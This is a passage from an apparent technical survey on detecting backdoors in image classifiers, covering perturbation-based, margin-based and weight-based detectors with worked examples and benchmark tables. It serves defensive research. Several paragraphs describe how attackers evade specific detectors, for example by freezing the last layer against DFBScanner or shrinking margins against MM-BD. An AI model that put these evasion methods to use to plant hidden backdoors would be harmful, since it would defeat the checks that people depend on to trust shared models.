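On the patch attack, K-arm made no mistakes, while FeatureRE flagged one clean model as backdoored. FeatureRE's advantage is that the same test also works on the other three attacks. A defender who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect would probably prefer it, while one worried only about patches could use a pixel-space search like K-arm.

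FeatureRE was also correct on 90% of models in a test where the trigger made the model assign each image to the class after its true one. Searching by pairs of classes helps here because each source class has its own target. Accuracy dropped when the defender had fewer than ten clean images per class, as it did for MAMF. Changing the three limits had less effect, and accuracy stayed between 90% and 95%.

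An attacker who knows how FeatureRE works can train a model to evade it. Wang, Mei and colleagues added a term to the training loss that makes the backdoor features depend on the rest of the image, which violates FeatureRE's main assumption. FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, not far above guessing. The change also lowered the model's clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.4% and the attack's success rate from 99.98% to 93.7%. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect on CIFAR-10 might reject the model for its low clean accuracy alone.

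## Perturbing one batch and measuring the error on the rest of the validation set

Trigger inversion usually needs a separate search for each class. A test that takes less computation adds one perturbation to many clean images and counts how many the model then misclassifies. In *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) compute the perturbation from a small batch of validation images and try it on the rest. They stop the search when the error on the batch reaches one threshold, then compare the error on the remaining images with a second threshold to decide whether the model has a backdoor. The defender needs white-box access and clean labelled images, but doesn't have to know the trigger or the target class.

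### The Odyssey detector

The detector first works out how to push a single image to the nearest decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. If the model assigns image x to class k, then for every other class j the detector computes

mⱼ = Mⱼ(x) − Mₖ(x) and nⱼ = ∇Mⱼ(x) − ∇Mₖ(x)

Here M is the model's score for a class and ∇M is the slope of that score with respect to each pixel value. If the scores changed linearly, the boundary with class j would be at a distance of |mⱼ| ÷ ‖nⱼ‖. The detector picks the class l with the shortest distance and takes the step

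t = (|mₗ| ÷ ‖nₗ‖²)·nₗ

Suppose a picture scores 6 for "stop", 4 for "speed limit" and 1 for "warning", and n has a length of 1 for "speed limit" and 5 for "warning". The boundary with "speed limit" is 2 away and the boundary with "warning" is 1 away. The step therefore goes towards "warning", even though that class has the lowest score.

The full procedure combines many such steps:

1. Draw a random batch of images from the validation set and start with a perturbation r of zero.
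2. Add r to every image in the batch, compute each image's step, and divide the step by its own length.
3. Add all these unit steps to r, then rescale r to length ξ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model's error on the batch exceeds ρ, or until J rounds are over.
5. Add the final r to all the other validation images. If the model's error on them is at least δ, call the model Trojaned.

Dividing each step by its length makes every image contribute equally to the direction, however far it is from a boundary. For CIFAR-10, Edraki and colleagues used ξ = 10, ρ = 0.5, J = 10 and δ = 0.5, with 40 images per class in the batch.

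Here is one round with invented numbers. The images have only two pixel values, the batch has four images, each image is 1.2 from a straight boundary, and ξ is 2.

| | Clean model | Trojaned model |
|---|---|---|
| Unit steps | (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0.6, −0.8) | (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6), (0.96, 0.28) |
| Sum | (0.6, 0.2) | (3.56, 0.28) |
| r, rescaled to length 2 | (1.90, 0.63) | (1.99, 0.16) |
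| Distance r moves each image towards its boundary | 1.90, 0.63, −1.90, 0.63 | 1.99, 1.69, 1.50, 1.96 |
| Images that cross | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Both perturbations have the same length, but in the clean model r moves the third image directly away from its boundary. The Trojaned model's batch error is 100%, so the search stops after one round. The clean model's batch error is 25%, so its search continues. Suppose that error reaches only 30% after ten rounds. The defender then tries each perturbation on 400 other images. If the Trojaned model misclassifies 344 of them (86%) and the clean model 100 (25%), a δ of 0.5 separates the two models.

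### Why one direction should work across images

With a patch trigger, changing the same few pixels can move every image to the target class. In a clean model, the easiest change for an image of a dog may have little in common with the easiest change for an image of a truck, so the steps for the two images partly cancel.

To check this, Edraki and colleagues computed the unit steps for 600 images per class on each CIFAR-10 model and measured how many directions the steps occupied, which would be one if they were all parallel. After the first few directions, the importance of each additional direction fell faster in Trojaned models than in clean ones. But the differences were small and not always as expected. In Trojaned models, the first 100 directions accounted for 3% more of the total variation than in clean models when each source class had its own target, and 2% less when all classes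 shared one.

The distance to the boundary is a less reliable sign. In the first TrojAI round, it averaged 3.44 in Trojaned models and 5.73 in clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.89 for models with a single target and 0.92 for clean models, but 0.97 for models with a target for each class. The detector also detects that last group, so a shorter distance can't fully explain why it works.

There is also a proof for very simple models. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, consider linear models and a simplified two-layer network. They show that poisoning makes the output more sensitive to small changes in the input, by at least a constant times

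(number of triggered images ÷ number of clean images) × length of the trigger

where the length is that of the change the trigger makes to the pixel values. With a tenth of the poison, the guaranteed sensitivity is also a tenth as large. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but it suggests that a small patch planted with very little poison should be harder to detect this way.

### When a setting is too low or too high

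Edraki and colleagues changed one setting at a time on their CIFAR-10 models. Each cell gives the setting's value and the share of models the detector classified correctly.

| Setting | Lower | Used in the main test | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the perturbation, ξ | 7.5: 76.1% | 10: 98.7% | 12.5: 69.4% |
| Batch error that ends the search, ρ | 0.4: 60.9% | 0.5: 98.7% | 0.6: 86.6% |
| Error that gives the verdict, δ | 0.3: 89.5% | 0.5: 98.7% | 0.7: 90.4% |

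If ξ is too low, the perturbation changes few labels in either clean or Trojaned models. At ξ = 5, the detector caught only 30% of the Trojaned models. If ξ is too high, the perturbation ruins the accuracy of clean models as well.

A low ρ ends the search before the perturbation is strong enough. With ρ at 0.3, the search can stop when r fools just over 30% of the batch. That r will probably fool a similar share of the other images, which is below a δ of 0.5. The detector detected only 9% of the Trojaned models at this setting. A high ρ prolongs the search on clean models too and produces more false alarms.

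With a low δ, the detector also flags clean models. At 0.2, only 56% of the models it flagged were Trojaned. At 0.8, it raised no false alarms but missed 28% of the Trojaned models.

Edraki and colleagues' conclusion that the detector isn't overly sensitive to its settings holds for δ, where accuracy stayed above 95% from 0.4 to 0.6, but not for ξ or ρ. Changing ξ by 25% in either direction lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The values used in the main test were also the best ones in all three comparisons, so a defender who has to guess them for an unfamiliar model would probably do worse.

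### The Odyssey models and the results

Odyssey is also the name of the dataset, which contains 3,460 models, about half of them clean. It has more than 1,000 models each for handwritten digits, pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10. Each digit model uses one of four small networks the team designed, and the others use DenseNet, GoogLeNet, VGG19 or ResNet18.

The triggers are 47 patch patterns and four colour filters. Most patches cover 1% to 3% of the picture and can appear anywhere in it. The poisoning rate is 15% to 20%, far above the 0.3% that can be enough for a fixed patch on CIFAR-10, so the dataset says little about lightly poisoned models. The attacks use three kinds of mapping from true class to target:

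- *Many-to-one*: every class goes to the same target.
- *Many-to-many*: each class has its own target.
- *Mixed*: the attack combines the two and leaves some classes alone.

A larger patch made many-to-one attacks more successful and the other two types less successful. In those two types, the model has to recognize both the trigger and the object, and a larger patch hides more of the object.

The table shows the share of models in each group that the detector classified correctly.

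| Dataset | Clean | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 80.2% | 91.8% | 92.7% | 96.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 81.6% | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 96.1% | 99.4% | 97.8% |

The detector flagged about one in five clean models on the digits. On Fashion-MNIST, it flagged no clean models but missed about a quarter of the Trojaned ones. The settings were the same for both datasets, and the different results suggest that each dataset needs its own settings.

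Edraki and colleagues also ran four other detectors on the CIFAR-10 models. MNTD, which learns from a pool of clean and Trojaned models, reached 92.5%. ULP, which learns a set of test images from such a pool, reached 68.6%. STRIP reached 67.3% and Neural Cleanse 66.8%. On a separate set of Tiny-ImageNet models that all shared one architecture, ULP outperformed the Odyssey detector, 96.5% to 75.6%.

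The detector doesn't require the trigger to be a patch. It classified 96.9% of models correctly in a test with colour filters and 84.6% in a test with models that had noise added during training.

### Comparing universal and per-image perturbations

A *universal* perturbation works on many images at once. In *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, a 2020 conference paper, Wang, Zhang and colleagues check whether a universal perturbation has the same effect inside the network as perturbations made for single images. Their detector needs only a few clean images per class.

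For each class k, it searches for two kinds of small masked pattern. The first is a single pattern that changes the label of every image from the other classes but leaves images of class k alone. The second is a separate pattern for each image that moves it into class k. If k is the backdoor's target, both searches should find the same shortcut. The detector therefore compares the features v and w that the two patterns produce in the network's second-to-last layer:

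cosine similarity = (v·w) ÷ (‖v‖·‖w‖)

The feature vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. In the example that Wang, Zhang and colleagues plot, the similarities for the target class are close to 1, and those for the other classes are spread around 0. The detector takes a percentile of each class's similarities, such as the median, and flags the class if that value reaches a threshold.

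The test set had 85 clean and 85 Trojaned models for CIFAR-10, road signs and a nine-class version of ImageNet. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector classified 84 of the clean models and 82 of the Trojaned ones correctly, while Neural Cleanse got 54 and 48 right. The detector used five images per class, or two per class for the road signs.

Backdoors that succeeded less often were harder to detect. The AUC was 0.99 when the attack succeeded 99% of the time, 0.95 at 82%, 0.91 at 65% and 0.82 at 30%. An attacker could therefore hide a backdoor better by accepting a less reliable trigger.

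The same paper has a version for a defender with no clean images. It starts from random-noise images, changes them to activate the network's neurons as strongly as possible, and flags a class whose score rises by more than a threshold. Its AUC was 0.99, though on only 10 clean and 10 Trojaned models per dataset.

### Clean models have universal perturbations too

A universal perturbation isn't evidence of a backdoor, since researchers first found such perturbations in ordinary trained classifiers, as *BackWeak* recounts. It is usually defined as a single vector v, no longer than some limit ε, that changes the predicted label of at least a set share of images. Many of these vectors also work on networks with a different architecture, whereas a planted trigger normally wouldn't.

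The evidence must therefore come from how small the perturbation can be, or from its shape. In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) report that perturbations computed from backdoored models need less strength than those from clean models, and they use this difference to detect backdoors in a test with 240 models. The difference can also be used to test individual images. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) computes a universal perturbation from 300 clean images and flags an incoming image if its predicted label stays the same when the perturbation is added.

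Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020), in *Cassandra*, measure strength by the *attack difficulty*:

γ = E ÷ S

E is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels, and S is the share of images on which the perturbation fools the model. A perturbation with E = 120 that fools the model on 80% of images has a difficulty of E/S = 150. If a perturbation with E = 60 fools another model on the same share of images, the difficulty is 75, which makes that model more suspicious.

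Cassandra trains a second neural network to distinguish the perturbations of clean models from those of Trojaned models, rather than applying a fixed threshold to γ. For every model, it computes ten pairs of universal perturbations from different batches. One perturbation in each pair has a limit on the largest change to any pixel, and the other has a limit on its overall length. The second network receives the whole perturbation, the 50 × 50 window where it is strongest (which may reveal the shape of a patch) and γ. It returns a probability that the model is Trojaned, which Cassandra averages over the ten pairs.

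On the first TrojAI round, one perturbation per model without γ gave 77.5% accuracy. Using ten perturbations raised this to 85.0%, adding γ raised it to 90.0%, and adding the second kind of perturbation raised it to 92.5%. The perturbation's shape thus provides much of the information, and γ adds to it. When Zhang and colleagues trained Cassandra on digit models with one trigger and tested it on models with another, accuracy was still at least 90%. But the training and test models used the same three architectures, so the result doesn't show that Cassandra works on architectures it wasn't trained on.

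Perturbations made for single images can also indicate a backdoor. Karayalçin and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial perturbations disproportionately changed the labels of clean images to the target class, so the resulting labels can suggest which class an attacker chose. They also cite work in which images with the trigger needed substantially more perturbation steps than clean images before their label changed.

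### Adversarial training and unfamiliar images

Adversarial training makes all of a network's classes harder to reach by a small change, which can hide the extra weakness that a backdoor creates. The third TrojAI round consists of adversarially trained models, and the Odyssey detector classified only 61.1% of them correctly. Edraki and colleagues attribute this partly to having only five images per class for the search, but the detector had no more in the second round and reached 73.0%, with δ apparently lowered to 15%. They also suggest that a backdoor may not create a dominant direction in adversarially trained models.

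Mirzaei and colleagues avoid the problem by perturbing images that don't belong to any of the model's classes. Adversarial training protects a model against changes to familiar images but leaves it vulnerable to changes to unfamiliar ones. Their method, TRODO, has four steps:

1. Distort clean images so severely that they no longer show a recognizable object. Without clean images from the model's own task, use distorted pictures from another dataset.
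2. Record the model's confidence in each one, which is the highest of its class probabilities.
3. Perturb each image within a length limit ε to raise that confidence as far as possible.
4. Average the increase over all the images. A large average is suspicious.

The limit ε and the threshold come from a *surrogate*, a clean model that the defender has. ε is the smallest perturbation that raises the surrogate's average confidence to 0.5. To set the threshold, TRODO converts each increase in confidence s on the surrogate to −ln(1 − s) and fits a normal distribution to the results. It then picks the value that would exceed all of 50 such scores 95% of the time, which is about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. If the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.10, the threshold is 0.56. A model whose confidence rises by 0.48 on average scores 0.65 and fails, while one with a rise of 0.22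 scores 0.25 and passes. However, the standard deviation comes from different images on a single clean model, so it doesn't measure how much clean models differ.

The main evaluation covered five datasets and eight kinds of attack, with equal numbers of clean and Trojaned models. When all classes shared a target, TRODO correctly classified 90.7% of ordinary models and 87.3% of adversarially trained ones. MM-BD, a test based on class margins, correctly classified 79.3% and 62.1%. Some of the other baselines look doubtful. When each class had its own target, Neural Cleanse scored 23.1% on ordinary models, below the 50% that a test would score by never raising an alarm.

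TRODO's accuracy depends on which unfamiliar images it uses. For CIFAR-10 models, its accuracy was 96.8% with STL-10, a similar set of photographs, and 78.7% with pictures of clothes. For digit models, it was 94.6% with the clothes and 70.9% with STL-10. Images that resemble the model's own data work best, so a defender has to know what kind of images the model normally classifies.

An attacker can also train a model to reduce the increase in confidence that TRODO measures. This training lowered TRODO's detection accuracy from 90.7% to 87.1% for attacks with one target class, and from 87.5% to 75.9% for attacks in which each class had its own target.

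The TrojAI rounds allow a rough comparison of all these methods. Each figure is the share of models classified correctly, and round 3 has the adversarially trained models.

| Method | Who ran it | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odyssey detector | Edraki and colleagues | 85.0% | 83.4% | 73.0% | 61.1% |
| Cassandra | Zhang and colleagues | 92.5% | 92.0% | – | – |
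| TRODO | Mirzaei and colleagues | 86.2% | 85.7% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| K-arm | Mirzaei and colleagues | 91.3% | 90.0% | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| Neural Cleanse | Edraki and colleagues | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.1% | – |
| Neural Cleanse | Zhang and colleagues | 67.5% | 74.0% | – | – |
| Neural Cleanse | Mirzaei and colleagues | 75.1% | 72.2% | – | – |

The three results for Neural Cleanse in round 1 differ by up to 16 points, so small gaps between methods from different papers are weak evidence that one is better. K-arm, a trigger-inversion scanner, beat TRODO in three of the four rounds, including the adversarially trained one, but was much slower, taking 27 minutes per model in round 3 against 2 minutes for TRODO. In round 11, TRODO's accuracy was only 61.3%. Looking back on the programme in 2026, Reese and colleagues still consider detection difficult and stress the need for several defences at once.

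### Perturbing the weights instead

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) perturbs the network rather than the images. It multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + a and its bias by 1 + b, where a and b are small numbers chosen to increase the loss on clean images. The resulting errors spread over many classes in a clean model, but in a Trojaned model many of them go to the target class, because the perturbation activates neurons that the backdoor uses.

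Repeated searches gave quite different results, so BAN adds a second step. It looks for a small set of features in the last hidden layer that is enough to classify clean images correctly, then removes that set. The remaining features should include those the backdoor uses. BAN flags a model if, with the noise in place and only the remaining features, the model assigns a large share of clean images to one class.

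The test covered three architectures on CIFAR-10, with 20 clean models and 20 BadNets models for each. The totals are as follows:

| Method | BadNets models flagged, of 60 | Clean models flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 59 | 0 |
| Neural Cleanse | 56 | 0 |
| BTI-DBF, improved version | 53 | 9 |
| Unicorn | 49 | 20 |
| FeatureRE | 46 | 10 |

The last three methods search for a trigger in the network's features. FeatureRE did worse here than in its own paper's test on patch triggers. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that a patch leaves a weaker trace in those features than newer triggers do, so methods tuned to strong traces can miss it.

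BAN is thus barely better than Neural Cleanse at detecting patch triggers in this test. Its advantage is with other triggers, such as those that change with each picture, for which BAN flagged 59 of 60 Trojaned models and Neural Cleanse flagged none. BAN is also faster than FeatureRE, taking 56 seconds for a ResNet18 model compared with 298.

The weight noise can also help repair a model. Xu, Liu and colleagues retrained a BadNets model to classify clean images correctly both with and without the noise. The attack success rate fell from 99.4% to 2.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.1%. Retraining on the same images without the noise left the attack success rate at 87.8%.

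## Testing a model by its class margins or its weights

People often upload a model to a sharing platform without any images. *FreeEagle* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the platform's staff may not be able to collect images for a model that diagnoses a rare disease. The staff can still construct artificial inputs or read the weights. TRODO uses unrelated images in this situation, but most of the tests below use no images.

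### MM-BD: the largest margin for each class

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, search for the input that the model assigns most decisively to each class. They use the raw scores, which the model later converts to probabilities. For class c, the search maximizes the margin

g_c(x) − (highest g_k(x) among the other classes k)

where g_c(x) is the raw score of input x for class c. If an input scores 30 for "stop", 12 for "speed limit" and 5 for "warning", its margin for "stop" is 18.

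The search starts from random pixel values and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the margin, staying within the valid range of colours. The result doesn't have to look like a picture of anything. Because a search can get stuck at a poor solution, the defender runs 30 of them per class and keeps the largest margin. A model with K classes gives K margins, and the defender then checks whether the largest is too large to be a matter of chance:

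1. Set aside the largest margin, r.
2. Fit a gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers, to the other K − 1 margins. This is the null distribution, which describes classes without a trigger.
3. Find H(r), the probability that a value from this distribution is at most r, and compute p = 1 − H(r)^(K−1).
4. If p is below 0.05, flag the model and name the class with the largest margin as the target.

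The result is called an order-statistic p-value because r is treated as the largest of several values. The power K − 1 is needed because the largest of many margins tends to be high even in a clean model.

Suppose nine of ten margins are 17, 18, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 22 and 23. Their mean is 20 and their standard deviation is 2. In a gamma distribution with that mean and standard deviation, only about 3% of values exceed 24. But if the tenth margin is 24, p is just over 0.2, so the model passes. The cut-off of 0.05 corresponds to a margin of about 25.4, and a margin of 30 gives a p below 0.0001. Neural Cleanse's median-based index also compares classes, but by the sizes of their recovered patterns.

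### Why a trigger enlarges the margin

The ordinary features of a class such as birds vary with species and camera angle, but a trigger looks much the same in every poisoned picture, so the network overfits to it. When the trigger is present, training raises the target class's score and lowers the scores of the other classes, which widens the margin.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model, in which each class's score is g_c(x) = w_c·x. Suppose the model classifies every training picture with a margin of at least τ. A clean picture x from class s then satisfies

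w_s·x − w_t·x ≥ τ

If the attacker adds the pattern v and changes the label to t, the model must also satisfy

w_t·(x + v) − w_s·(x + v) ≥ τ

Adding the two lines gives w_t·v − w_s·v ≥ 2τ. If τ is 5, the pattern has to cancel a lead of 5 for the true class and then create a lead of 5 for the target, for a total of 10.

The derivation doesn't depend on the shape, size or colour of v, so the test should work for many kinds of trigger. However, the derivation doesn't prove that the target class has the largest margin, because it gives a minimum for that margin but doesn't limit the others, and it compares the target only with the source class.

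### How well the margin test works

The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 models that each test classified correctly, with 30 models per row. For a Trojaned model, the test also had to identify the right target class. Neural Cleanse used ten clean images per class and MM-BD used none.

| Models | MM-BD | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.7% | 56.7% |
| BadNets patch, all other classes as sources | 100% | 96.7% |
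| BadNets patch, one source class | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| One-colour patch, all other classes as sources | 100% | 76.7% |
| One-colour patch, one source class | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Change to one pixel, all other classes as sources | 100% | 36.7% |

Neural Cleanse caught more of the patches with one source class, but it also flagged 43% of the clean models. MM-BD took 27 seconds per model, compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse.

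A cut-off of 0.05 should produce false alarms on 5% of clean models, but on CIFAR-10 it produced them on 11.3%. Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute this to having only nine margins to fit the null distribution. Leaving out a clean model's largest margin probably adds to the problem, because it makes the fitted distribution too narrow. Lowering the cut-off to 0.005 eliminated the false alarms but reduced the true positive rate from 91.3% to 82.3%.

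MM-BD can also flag a clean model if one class had far more training images than the others. It can miss an attack that makes every class a target, because then all the margins are large and none stands out. A defender with clean models for comparison can still apply a fixed threshold to the margins, which separated clean models from attacked ones almost perfectly in a test with ten such attacks.

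An attacker who controls training can reduce the target class's margin and enlarge the others. One model trained this way had a p-value of 0.34, well above the cut-off, and its trigger still worked 96.0% of the time. But the attack is slow. One extra pass through the training data took 642 minutes, while ordinary training took 35 minutes in total.

### Removing a class's own features

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, December 2025) addresses two situations in which the margin test fails. When very little training data is poisoned, the trigger may be too weak to make the target class's margin stand out. A class that looks very different from the rest can also have a naturally large margin, which causes a false alarm in a clean model or hides the real target in a Trojaned one.

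Their solution relies on the fact that the target class's margin comes from both the trigger and the class's ordinary features, while every other margin comes from ordinary features alone. If the search can't use a class's ordinary features, most margins should shrink a lot, but the target's should stay fairly large.

Suppose, for example, that the model is linear and the search looks for the highest score w·y among inputs y of length 1. That highest score equals the length of w. A clean class has w = (3, 4, 0) and the target has w = (3, 0, 2), where the 2 comes from the trigger. The clean class scores 5 and the target about 3.6, so the clean class looks more suspicious. If the clean images of both classes vary only in the first two coordinates, and the search allows only inputs at right angles to those images, the clean class scores 0 and the target scores 2.

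In a deep network, the method, CSO for short, approximates this in three steps:

1. Take ten clean images of the class and record their features at the last convolutional layer.
2. Learn a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature. The masked features should be enough for the network to classify the images correctly, and the remaining features should not.
3. Search for the largest margin as before, but minimize −margin + λ·C. The penalty C is the average cosine similarity between the features of the artificial input and the masked features of the clean images, with negative values counted as 0.

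Yang and colleagues set λ to 400 so that the two terms had similar influence. Unlike MM-BD, their test requires clean images, but five per class worked almost as well as ten. With a single image per class, the test wrongly flagged 30% of clean models.

To make detection difficult, they used the lowest poisoning rates at which the attacks still worked well. The table gives the share of correct verdicts on CIFAR-10 with a 3 × 3 patch and a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

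| Models | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86% | 96% |
| Every class goes to the target | 82% | 92% |
| One source class | 66% | 96% |
| One source class, mixed labels | 40% | 70% |

In the mixed-label attack, the attacker also puts the trigger on pictures from other classes and keeps their correct labels, much as the TrojAI team did with its counterexamples. This cut the share of pictures from those classes that the trigger accidentally sent to the target from 54% to 25%, and made the backdoor much harder to detect. When the attacker tripled the number of these correctly labelled pictures, the detection rate with CSO dropped to 46%.

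On German road signs, CSO raised detection from 52% to 78% for a patch that works on every class, and the share of clean models that passed from 76% to 86%. It can also be added to other detectors. With Neural Cleanse, it raised detection of the CIFAR-10 patch from 90% to 100% when every class was a source, but lowered detection from 94% to 90% when only one was.

Each percentage comes from five runs on each of ten models. Runs on the same model aren't independent, so differences of a few points mean little. The gains were smaller in harder settings. For the mixed-label patch on a vision transformer, MM-BD detected nothing and CSO detected only 20%.

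An attacker could try to defeat CSO by making the trigger resemble the target class. Yang and colleagues tested this with pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for "dog", and CSO still detected at least 90% of the backdoors. It detected only 40% when the attack trained the network to give triggered and clean pictures similar features, while plain MM-BD detected none.

### FreeEagle: starting in the middle of the network

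FreeEagle generates artificial signals at a layer inside the network instead of artificial images. Fu, Zhang and colleagues assume that the earlier layers detect the trigger and the later layers give it priority over other classes' features. To do that, the later layers have to weaken the influence of those features and strengthen that of the trigger. This should slightly raise the target class's probability even when there is no trigger, perhaps from 0.00001 to 0.01.

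The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the network at an early or middle layer, such as the 8th in VGG16.
2. For each class, search for a signal at that layer that makes the later layers predict the class with high confidence, with a penalty on strong signals. Do this twice and average the results.
3. Run each averaged signal through the later layers and record the probabilities of all the other classes.
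4. For each class, average the probabilities it received from the other classes' signals. Then compute

M = (largest average − Q3) ÷ (Q3 − Q1)

A quarter of the averages fall below the first quartile, Q1, and three quarters fall below the third, Q3. Suppose the averages for ten classes, in thousandths, are 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 25. Q1 is 2 and Q3 is 5, so M is (25 − 5)/(5 − 2), or about 6.7. If the largest average were 8 instead of 25, M would be 1.

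A low M can also be suspicious. In a clean CIFAR-10 model, "cat" gets a fairly high average because cats resemble dogs. A weak backdoor can raise a second class to a similar level, which widens the gap between the quartiles and lowers M. Clean models usually have an M of about 1, so FreeEagle uses |M − 1| as its score for colour images. The two models in the example score 5.7 and 0.

The main test of FreeEagle used four datasets. With a separate threshold for each dataset and type of attack, FreeEagle detected 97% to 99% of the Trojaned models whose patches worked on every class, with a false positive rate of 3% to 4%. It detected 71% to 89% of those whose patches worked only on certain source classes. With one threshold for all the models, it detected 65% of the Trojaned models, with a false positive rate of 4%. This result is more realistic, because a defender doesn't know the type of attack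 in advance.

It was still much better than the 11% that Fu, Zhang and colleagues measured for DF-TND, the version of Wang, Zhang and colleagues' universal-perturbation test that needs no images. DF-TND had done well in a small test in its own paper, but here it detected none of the CIFAR-10 models whose patches worked on every class.

FreeEagle took between 18 seconds and 18 minutes per model. It works better with more classes, because quartiles of only a few values are unreliable. The poisoning rate for attacks on every class was 20%, so the results are little evidence of how it performs on lightly poisoned models. FreeEagle needs no images, but the researchers set its threshold using clean models from the same collection.

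### Reading the last layer

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced DFBScanner, the fastest of these tests. It examines only the weights and biases of the last layer, without running the model. That layer computes each class's score as w·f + b, where f is the list of features, w is the class's weights and b is a constant called the bias.

Training on triggered pictures changes w and b for the target class. If the trigger produces strong, distinctive features, the target's weights on those features tend to grow. If it produces only a slight change in the features, training may raise the bias or adjust a few weights instead. No single number captures every case, so Yu and colleagues start from twelve measures of each class:

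| What it describes | Measures |
|---|---|
| Distribution of the weights | Mean, absolute mean, variance, standard deviation |
| Size of the weights | Average absolute weight, length of the weight vector, share of the total energy |
| Bias | The bias alone, added to the sum of the weights, or added to their average |
| Relation to other classes and certainty | Average cosine distance from the other classes' weights, and a measure of certainty based on the weights |

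They derive further measures from these, such as the distance from the average class, for a total of 62 indicators. For each architecture and dataset, they select a useful subset. They average the selected indicators to score each class. The test computes the cosine similarity between the model's list of scores and the average list for clean models, and flags the model if the similarity is below a threshold λ. The class with the highest score is the suspected target.

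Suppose clean models with four classes have average scores of (0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6). A new model with scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.996 to these averages. A model with scores of (0.4, 0.3, 0.9, 0.4) has a similarity of 0.905, so a test with a λ of 0.95 would flag it and identify the third class.

Yu and colleagues compared DFBScanner with earlier tests on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, covering twelve architectures and both visible and faint triggers.

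| Test | True positive rate | False positive rate | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | 38.7% | 21.4% | 456 seconds |
| FreeEagle | 37.9% | 12.4% | 598 seconds |
| Highest average weight in the last layer | 64.1% | 11.4% | 0.23 milliseconds |
| DFBScanner | 97.2% | 0.95% | 1.06 milliseconds |

The false positive rate of 0.95% is two models out of 210. On the full collection (4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models), the true positive rate was almost the same, but the false positive rate was 4.2% overall and 7.1% on CIFAR-10.

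MM-BD and FreeEagle did far worse here than in their own papers, even though Yu and colleagues adjusted the thresholds for each architecture and dataset. The wider range of architectures and triggers explains only part of the difference, since MM-BD detected just 60% of the digit models, all of which had a BadNets patch. In the CSO experiments, plain MM-BD detected 82% of patches at a much lower poisoning rate. The margin test's detection rate apparently depends a lot on how the models were trained, so the rate from a single paper isn't a reliable guide for a defender.

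DFBScanner is fast enough to check a model repeatedly while it is in use. Some attacks change a few bits of a running model's memory, often in the last layer. DFBScanner detected all 40 models attacked in this way, while MM-BD detected 17.

DFBScanner is also easy to evade. An attacker can train a clean model, freeze its last layer and plant the backdoor in the earlier layers. Against this attack, DFBScanner detected 11.7% of the CIFAR-10 models and 2.5% of the road-sign models. This evasion lowered the attack success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points, which many attackers would probably accept.

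### Why weight tests need clean models for comparison

DFBScanner needs no images, but Yu and colleagues trained another 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose its indicators and thresholds. Weights have no natural baseline for judging whether a value is suspicious. A class may have large weights because of the architecture, the balance of the training data or the random starting weights. Tajalli and colleagues found that retraining with another seed can change a weight statistic more than a BadNets backdoor does.

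A defender without a prepared set of reference models can sometimes compare suspect models with one another, but this works only if most of them are clean. Yu and colleagues placed at most three backdoored models in each group of clean ones with the same architecture and dataset, then looked for models that differed from the rest. On CIFAR-10, this method found 17 of 18 backdoored models and flagged none of the 126 clean ones.

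The best reference is the exact model the attacker started from. If a supplier fine-tuned a public model, the defender can subtract the public weights and examine only the changes. This helps explain why weight analysis was easier on the TrojAI models that started from pretrained weights.

Without such a reference, the signal is harder to find in a large network. Suppose a backdoor shifts k of a network's n weights by d standard deviations each, and the weights otherwise vary independently. The average of all the weights then shifts by

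k·d ÷ √n

measured in standard deviations of that average. With k = 100 and d = 2, the shift is 2.8 in a last layer of 5,120 weights, the size of ResNet18's last layer for ten classes. Over all of the network's roughly 11 million weights, it is 0.06, far too small to notice. Real weights aren't independent, but an average over a large network dilutes a local change in much the same way.

A test of the last layer can miss a backdoor whose changes to the weights are spread over several layers. On CIFAR-10, DFBScanner detected only 80% of backdoored VGG16 models and 66% of backdoored small networks with six convolutional layers. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that both networks end in several fully connected layers, so the changes are spread across those layers.

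Training a detector on every weight separately avoids the averaging but can overfit. If each of 11 million weights has a 1% chance of appearing to separate clean from Trojaned reference models by chance, about 110,000 will do so. A detector can fit these chance differences perfectly and still fail on a new model, so it needs either many more reference models or a small set of statistics chosen in advance.

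## Setting the threshold and judging the result

Every test described so far compares a score with a cut-off. Published tests usually recommend a cut-off, but one that worked on the models in the original paper can flag most of the clean models in another collection. Before relying on a test's result, a defender has to find out how often the test raises false alarms on models or images like their own.

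### Five ways to choose a cut-off

| Method | Example | What the defender needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
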